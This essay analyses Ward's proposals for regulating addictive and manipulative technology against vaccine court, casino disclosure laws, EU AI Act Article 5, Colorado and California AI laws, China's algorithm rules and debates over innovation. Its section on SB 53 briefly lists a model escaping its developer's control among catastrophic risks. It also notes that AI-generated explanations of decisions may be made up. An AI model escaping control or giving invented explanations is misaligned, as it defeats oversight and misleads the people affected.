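Anyone with a covered injury has to go through the program before suing the maker, and the right to sue afterward is limited. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that the 1986 act bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. The power of federal law to override state law in this way is called preemption. K.G.M. won in Los Angeles with a claim about design, so a faithful copy of the vaccine program for social media would have ended her case before trial.

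A compensation fund modeled on vaccine court would also have kept Meta's documents private. The manufacturer is not a party in vaccine court, claimants have no automatic right to discovery, and many payments come from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. Ward values lawsuits largely because they bring out evidence, so using both remedies for the same product would require changing one of them.

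The tax is also a problem because a maker pays the same 75 cents whether its vaccine injures many people or none. This matters less for vaccines, because the government reviews each one before sale and monitors its safety afterward. Social media companies face no such review, so they could pay a flat tax without changing their products. Congress could charge each company for the injuries its own product causes, but it would need a way to count those injuries.

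An injury table would be even harder to write. A vaccination has a date, and any allergic reaction soon follows. K.G.M. became ill over years of using two apps. No time limit in a table would sensibly cover that, so most claimants would still have to prove causation case by case.

The program has trouble even with vaccines. EHN's *Kennedy's proposed vaccine court overhaul could trigger lawsuits and disrupt supply* describes it as slow, understaffed and backlogged. KFF Health News' *This Teen Never Got His Day in Vaccine Court* tells of Keithron Thomas, who was 11 when he felt a sharp pain after a routine shot in 2019 and still has chronic pain in his arm and shoulder. A no-fault fund can also be less generous than this one. The emergency program that covered COVID-19 vaccines pays only for the most serious injuries, requires stronger proof and gives people one year to file.

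Politics can also disrupt a compensation fund. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has suggested adding autism to the vaccine injury table despite the lack of scientific evidence. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers warned him in a letter that the changes he was considering could drive vaccine makers out of the market and cause shortages. A table of chatbot injuries would be more vulnerable to political pressure because the science is much less settled.

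The model fits best where the public needs the product, its makers might actually stop making it, and injuries are rare and easy to date. Self-driving cars, which AI and Faith's reviewer mentions, come fairly close because a crash has a time and a place, but Instagram does not fit. Ward could reconcile his two remedies by allowing lawsuits first and creating a fund later, which is roughly how the vaccine program came about, though the companies would have a strong incentive to ask for the fund before discovery begins.

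### What casinos know about their customers

Ward told Pedersen that Massachusetts requires casinos to turn over data on the behavior of their most addicted customers, "which is basically all their data". The law, passed in 2011, is broader. It requires casinos to give the state gaming commission the records from their loyalty cards and other tracking systems, whether or not the player is addicted. After a nonprofit removes names and other identifying details, qualified researchers can use the records to study how addiction develops and how to detect it.

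The results have been less impressive. The state's first casino opened in 2015, and researchers were still pressing for the records in 2022, which suggests that a duty to disclose needs a deadline and someone willing to enforce it.

Ward gave a looser example on The Jordan Harbinger Show, where he said that a Canadian law makes casinos offer problem gamblers a way off the floor, and that casinos can tell from the pattern of play when someone has lost control. Canada's provinces regulate gambling, so the rules differ from one to another. Casinos in Saskatchewan were early users of software that flags risky play so that staff can approach the player. Ontario requires online gambling companies to watch for and respond to signs of harm. Nova Scotia made people register for a tracking card before they could play its video lottery machines, then scrapped the system in 2014 because few players used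 the tools that came with it.

There is decent evidence that problem gamblers can be spotted from their data. Ward cites Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist who studies slot machines and says the signs of addiction are visible as soon as one looks at the data. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2023) matched the accounts of 1,287 online casino players with their answers to a problem gambling questionnaire. Those who reported problems lost more per session, deposited money more often during a session and emptied their accounts more often. The players all came from one casino and had chosen to answer, but the pattern was clear enough for software to use.

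A casino that sees this pattern can send an employee to offer the gambler a helpline number or a free dinner. The social casino companies took the second approach by giving their heaviest spenders personal hosts. Ward sees something similar on TikTok, where a video of a woman suggesting that he go to bed appears after he has scrolled for a long time. He takes this as proof that the company knows he is addicted and will be back tomorrow. But a simple timer could trigger the same video, so outsiders would need the company's data to find out whether he is right.

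### A similar duty for apps and chatbots

A Massachusetts-style law for apps would have to cover more than hours of use. Researchers would also want to know when people use the app, how often they delete it and return, and what the company's own experiments with autoplay or notifications found. The law should also forbid companies from using signs of addiction for marketing. Otherwise, a company required to identify vulnerable people could target them as customers.

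Chatbot records are harder to disclose privately than loyalty-card records, which are mostly times and amounts, because a single sentence typed to a chatbot can identify its author. Companies could publish counts instead of conversations, as OpenAI did in October 2025 when it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But OpenAI chose the definition and did the counting itself, and a disclosure law would let someone else check both.

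The law would then have to specify what the company should do about such users. In the interview that TWiT summarizes, Ward described what he called the heroin problem. An AI assistant learns that its user is addicted to heroin, and its makers have to decide whether it should push for rehab, make the addiction easier to live with, or book the appointment with the dealer. A casino can refuse the next bet, but a chatbot that ends the conversation may cut off a person who has nobody else to talk to.

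These difficulties are a reason to begin with disclosure, since legislators can ask for company records without first settling what agency is. Ward's call to treat the matter as public health also makes most sense here. Public health officials study whole populations and can require changes to a product without proving which person it harmed. That approach suits a technology that may have a small average effect but badly harm a minority of users. Company data could show how large that minority is and which features affect it. The data might also show that Ward has exaggerated the danger.

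The states had a chance to ask for this when they settled with Meta, but they will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Massachusetts at least included outside researchers in its law.

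## How the proposals compare with AI laws since 2022

Since *The Loop* came out, lawmakers in Europe, China and the United States have adopted or proposed measures similar to most of those Ward asks for. Nothing suggests that they got the ideas from him. The EU, for example, published its first draft of a ban on manipulation by AI in April 2021, nine months before the book. The laws are useful for comparison because their drafters had to turn concerns like his into rules that a regulator or court can apply.

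### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to banning the exploitation of unconscious decisions that Ward describes. It addresses both the techniques a system uses, in Article 5(1)(a), and the vulnerabilities it exploits, in Article 5(1)(b). It has applied since February 2, 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

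According to *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a regulator applying Article 5(1)(a) must show that several conditions are all met, including that the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique works outside awareness, like an image flashed too quickly to notice, while a manipulative one typically exploits a bias or psychological weakness. The ban also covers people who recognize the influence but can't resist it. This fits Ward's experience, since he knows that TikTok has hooked him and keeps scrolling. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, because a system can learn it from its training data.

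The technique must also distort behavior by appreciably reducing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Persuasion remains legal. The Commission's example of persuasion is a system that makes personalized recommendations with transparent algorithms and user controls. A social media company would probably describe its own feed that way. Finally, the distorted behavior must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission weighs how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

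Article 5(1)(b) applies only to systems that exploit a vulnerability that comes from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The system must also distort behavior and cause significant harm, or be likely to. A regulator doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or show that anyone became less able to make an informed decision. The Commission doesn't count loneliness as one of these vulnerabilities because anyone can be lonely, but a company that exploits it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

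### A casino that looks for addicts

Suppose an online casino's recommendation system uses betting records to predict which customers are addicted, then offers them free credit at the hour when they find it hardest to refuse. The prediction alone is legal, and a casino could also use it to suggest that those customers take a break. The timed offer looks much more like manipulation. The Commission gives a similar example of a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

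To show distorted behavior, a regulator would need evidence that the credit was likely to make people place bets they otherwise would not have. The casino's own experiments would be the best evidence, so even this ban would be easier to enforce with the disclosure Ward wants. Losing one's savings would almost certainly count as significant harm, but losing €20 once would not.

Article 5(1)(b) does not list addiction as a vulnerability. A lasting gambling disorder might qualify as a disability, and the Commission says over-indebtedness may qualify as an economic situation. But software that selects people by their betting pattern isn't clearly exploiting either one, so Article 5(1)(a) is the better route. Children get stronger protection. The Commission describes a game that uses AI to give them personalized, unpredictable rewards so that they play compulsively, which is similar to what social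 casino games do to adults.

### Little enforcement, and a high threshold

All this is informed guesswork, because regulators have hardly used the bans. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted in May that there was little practical experience with the bans and that the enforcement rules would apply only from August 2, 2026. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found contact points listed for only eight of the 27 by the following March.

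The authorities can now make a company correct or withdraw a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can also investigate prohibited practices, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Critics doubt that the bans will catch much. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the combined conditions a high threshold with some highly subjective elements. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) objected to the original draft because harm can accumulate without any single event serious enough to trigger the ban. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* doesn't discuss Article 5, but it argues more generally that regulators who wait for a diagnosis such as depression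 or addiction act after months or years of damage to attention and judgment.

The European Commission partly answers this by accepting that psychological harm can build up over time. But it also says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Ward's loop is a slow narrowing of choices across a whole society, and most of it would fall below the threshold. When respondents to a consultation raised addictive design, the Commission answered that the bans already cover the worst cases and promised to monitor the rest, including AI companions.

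Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may sooner restrain the behavior-shaping technology that concerns Ward. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates, and a regulator doesn't have to show that the design changed a particular person's decision. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok under the Act for addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its recommendation system.

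### Decisions nobody can explain

For cases like those of Michele Gilman's clients, who lose benefits because of software nobody can explain, Ward suggested in 2026 either liability for discriminatory effects or extra liability for anyone who uses a system they can't inspect. He told The Jordan Harbinger Show that companies often win state contracts and then experiment on the poor, who can't afford to sue. He also criticized a Medicare program in which, he says, some vendors earn a bonus for each claim they deny. (Medicare officials say licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to deny.)

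American employment law already contains much of the rule on discriminatory effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can break the law, even unintentionally, by using a test that excludes far more Black applicants than white ones, unless the test is related to the job. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which sells hiring software, on this principle. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time.

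In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. The next year she let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The rulings don't settle whether the software discriminates, but the plaintiffs can try to prove it from the pattern of rejections, without explaining how the software reached each one.

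Gilman's clients often need an argument other than discrimination, because a person who loses food stamps through a software error may not have suffered any. The better argument is that the Constitution entitles people to a fair procedure before the state takes away their benefits. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), disabled people in Idaho won on this ground after the state used an unreliable formula to set their Medicaid budgets. A person who finds a lawyer can therefore already win against an agency that can't explain its decision.

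Colorado's AI act of 2024 came closest to a general law on the subject. It covered important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care, insurance and public services. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unlawful discriminatory effects. They also had to give people reasons for an adverse decision and a chance to appeal it. This was weaker than Ward's proposal, because a company that took reasonable care could escape liability. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so Gilman's clients could not have sued under it.

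The act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days after that, according to an article by Andy Jung of TechFreedom for the Washington Legal Foundation. In May the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which Jung describes as narrower. Because Colorado had agreed to the pause, the episode is weak evidence about whether such a law is constitutional, but it shows how quickly a state may back down when the federal government joins a company's lawsuit.

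Ward's idea of extra liability for systems nobody can inspect would be hard to write into law. Most modern AI is opaque to some degree, so the rule could cover nearly all of it. A company could also have the AI generate an explanation for its decision, which Harbinger pointed out may be made up. Testing for discriminatory effects is easier. For example, a tester can submit the same application with a different age. That makes the effects rule the more practical of Ward's two suggestions, though it doesn't cover people whom a system treats badly without discriminating.

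### Chatbots and children

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. These reminders are a mild form of friction. The law also allows the kind of lawsuit Ward wants, since people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

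An earlier draft of SB 243 would have stopped chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, the method that makes slot machines so compelling. Before passing the bill, legislators kept the warnings but removed this limit on habit-forming design, which was the part closest to Ward's concerns.

The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 but which has not become law, would go further. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue over defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes distorting a person's behavior in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. This is the closest any American proposal comes to Ward's behavioral harm, which the verdicts against Meta and YouTube did not establish as a separate injury. But courts would have to decide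 when a distortion is highly offensive, and an extra hour of scrolling probably wouldn't qualify.

COPPA 2.0 deals with an earlier step in the loop, the collection of data. The bill would extend the 1998 law on children's data to everyone under 17 and ban advertising targeted at them individually. The Senate approved a version in 2024 by 91 votes to 3 as part of a larger package, but the House never voted on it. The bill would not protect adults, and companies could still design feeds to keep teenagers scrolling.

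The Federal Trade Commission can demand information without a new law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. Ward wants lawyers to ask much the same questions.

The FTC's demands in 2026 are broader. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). These disclosures go to the regulator, so the public may see little of them unless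 the agency brings a case.

### The fight over preemption

Federal law could preempt all the state laws, though Congress has been reluctant to do this for AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and Republicans later failed to put preemption into the annual defense bill, according to WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order singles out laws in California and Colorado, but the Economic Policy Institute points out that it doesn't automatically override any state law.

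Ward opposed the order while it was still a draft. In *Trump considers order to override state regulations on artificial intelligence*, he told Bennett and Merchant that state laws were the only AI laws Americans had, and that the government wanted to remove them without proposing a replacement. He also cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

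Ward overstated the case slightly, since Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes, in April 2025. He also said a few weeks later that all 50 states had passed some AI regulation. All 50 had considered it that year, but about 38 had adopted any.

By June 2026 the administration was looking to Congress again. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. As Jung describes the draft, states could still regulate how companies offer and use AI, and their general laws would remain, so SB 243 and ordinary lawsuits over product design would probably survive. Some Democrats attacked the draft at once, and Jung concluded that Congress was gridlocked. A broader bill that also covered the use of AI would threaten Ward's proposals more, because it could end state lawsuits as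 well as state regulation.

### China's rules

People who hear Ward speak sometimes point out that China already regulates technology for its effects on the mind. He told The Creative Process that, as a worried parent of teenagers, he likes China's limits on children's use of social media, and he thinks its demands for transparency about algorithms are really positive. But China also requires companies to show that their algorithms agree with Communist Party doctrine. Ward doesn't want control that top-down, or a president with a four-year term making such choices. He wants something between China's system and no rules.

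China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, two months after *The Loop* came out. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, make companies register important algorithms with the government, and let users turn off personalized recommendations. These provisions are closer to Ward's proposals than any American law is. But the same rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", which in practice means content the Communist Party approves of.

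Ward exaggerates China's limits on children when he says that the law forbids younger ones to scroll on anything like TikTok. China restricts people under 18 to about three hours of online gaming a week, but the 40-minute daily limit for children under 14 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, began in 2021 as the company's own policy.

A democracy could copy the ban on addictive algorithms without the political instructions. It would still have to choose who decides whether an algorithm is addictive, and prevent that official from using the power to punish content the government dislikes. Ward's preference for courts and juries helps with this, because a president can direct a ministry more easily than a court or jury.

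### Rules for the most powerful models

Many of the best-known AI rules have a different purpose from Ward's proposals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the most powerful models. The largest must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law also requires companies to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who warn of danger. Ward defended it on PBS because it lets the public see the companies' safety procedures. However, it gives the public little information about how AI shapes people's behavior.

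SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An app that drew 100,000 people into compulsive gambling, one by one over several years, would not count. The law is also limited to certain kinds of danger, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control.

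The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary and concentrates on how companies manage safety. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This arrangement could serve Ward's aims if the auditors also examined what a product does to its users' habits. Rules aimed at catastrophes allow a company with excellent security to sell a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking all night.

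### Does regulation slow innovation?

Supporters of preemption say that state rules will dampen innovation and growth, according to *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* (Bedayn, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, complained that 50 states were running in 50 directions. The administration also argues that a patchwork of rules would let China catch up.

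Ward replies that China regulates AI heavily and still moves fast. In the interview that TWiT summarizes, he called the idea that regulation prevents America from competing "ridiculous". His example is a good answer to the claim that strict rules make rapid progress impossible. But China might have moved faster without its rules, so the example doesn't rule out that regulation slows progress.

There is evidence that regulation can reduce the number of products on offer. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Regulation can also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites used fewer outside technology vendors after the GDPR, and that Google's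 share of the remaining business grew.

Ward concedes part of this. In *Trump's executive order limits state regulations of artificial intelligence*, he told Bennett, Norris and Antwi-Boasiako that a patchwork of state laws favors big companies, which can afford large compliance teams, but that AI now makes it fairly easy to draw up a checklist that satisfies every state. That is too optimistic, since a startup with a good checklist still has to pay for testing, records and lawyers. A better solution is to exempt small companies, as SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

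But a small company can also make a very addictive app, so a size limit suits paperwork requirements better than a ban on harmful design. Ward's strongest reply concerns the kind of innovation a rule would prevent. Software developers are used to releasing a product early and fixing it as more people use it. Ward told The Creative Process that this fails when the product itself does damage, because each sale of a car that blows up makes the problem worse. If a rule stops a company from finding a better way to keep teenagers awake, Ward would count the lost innovation as a benefit.
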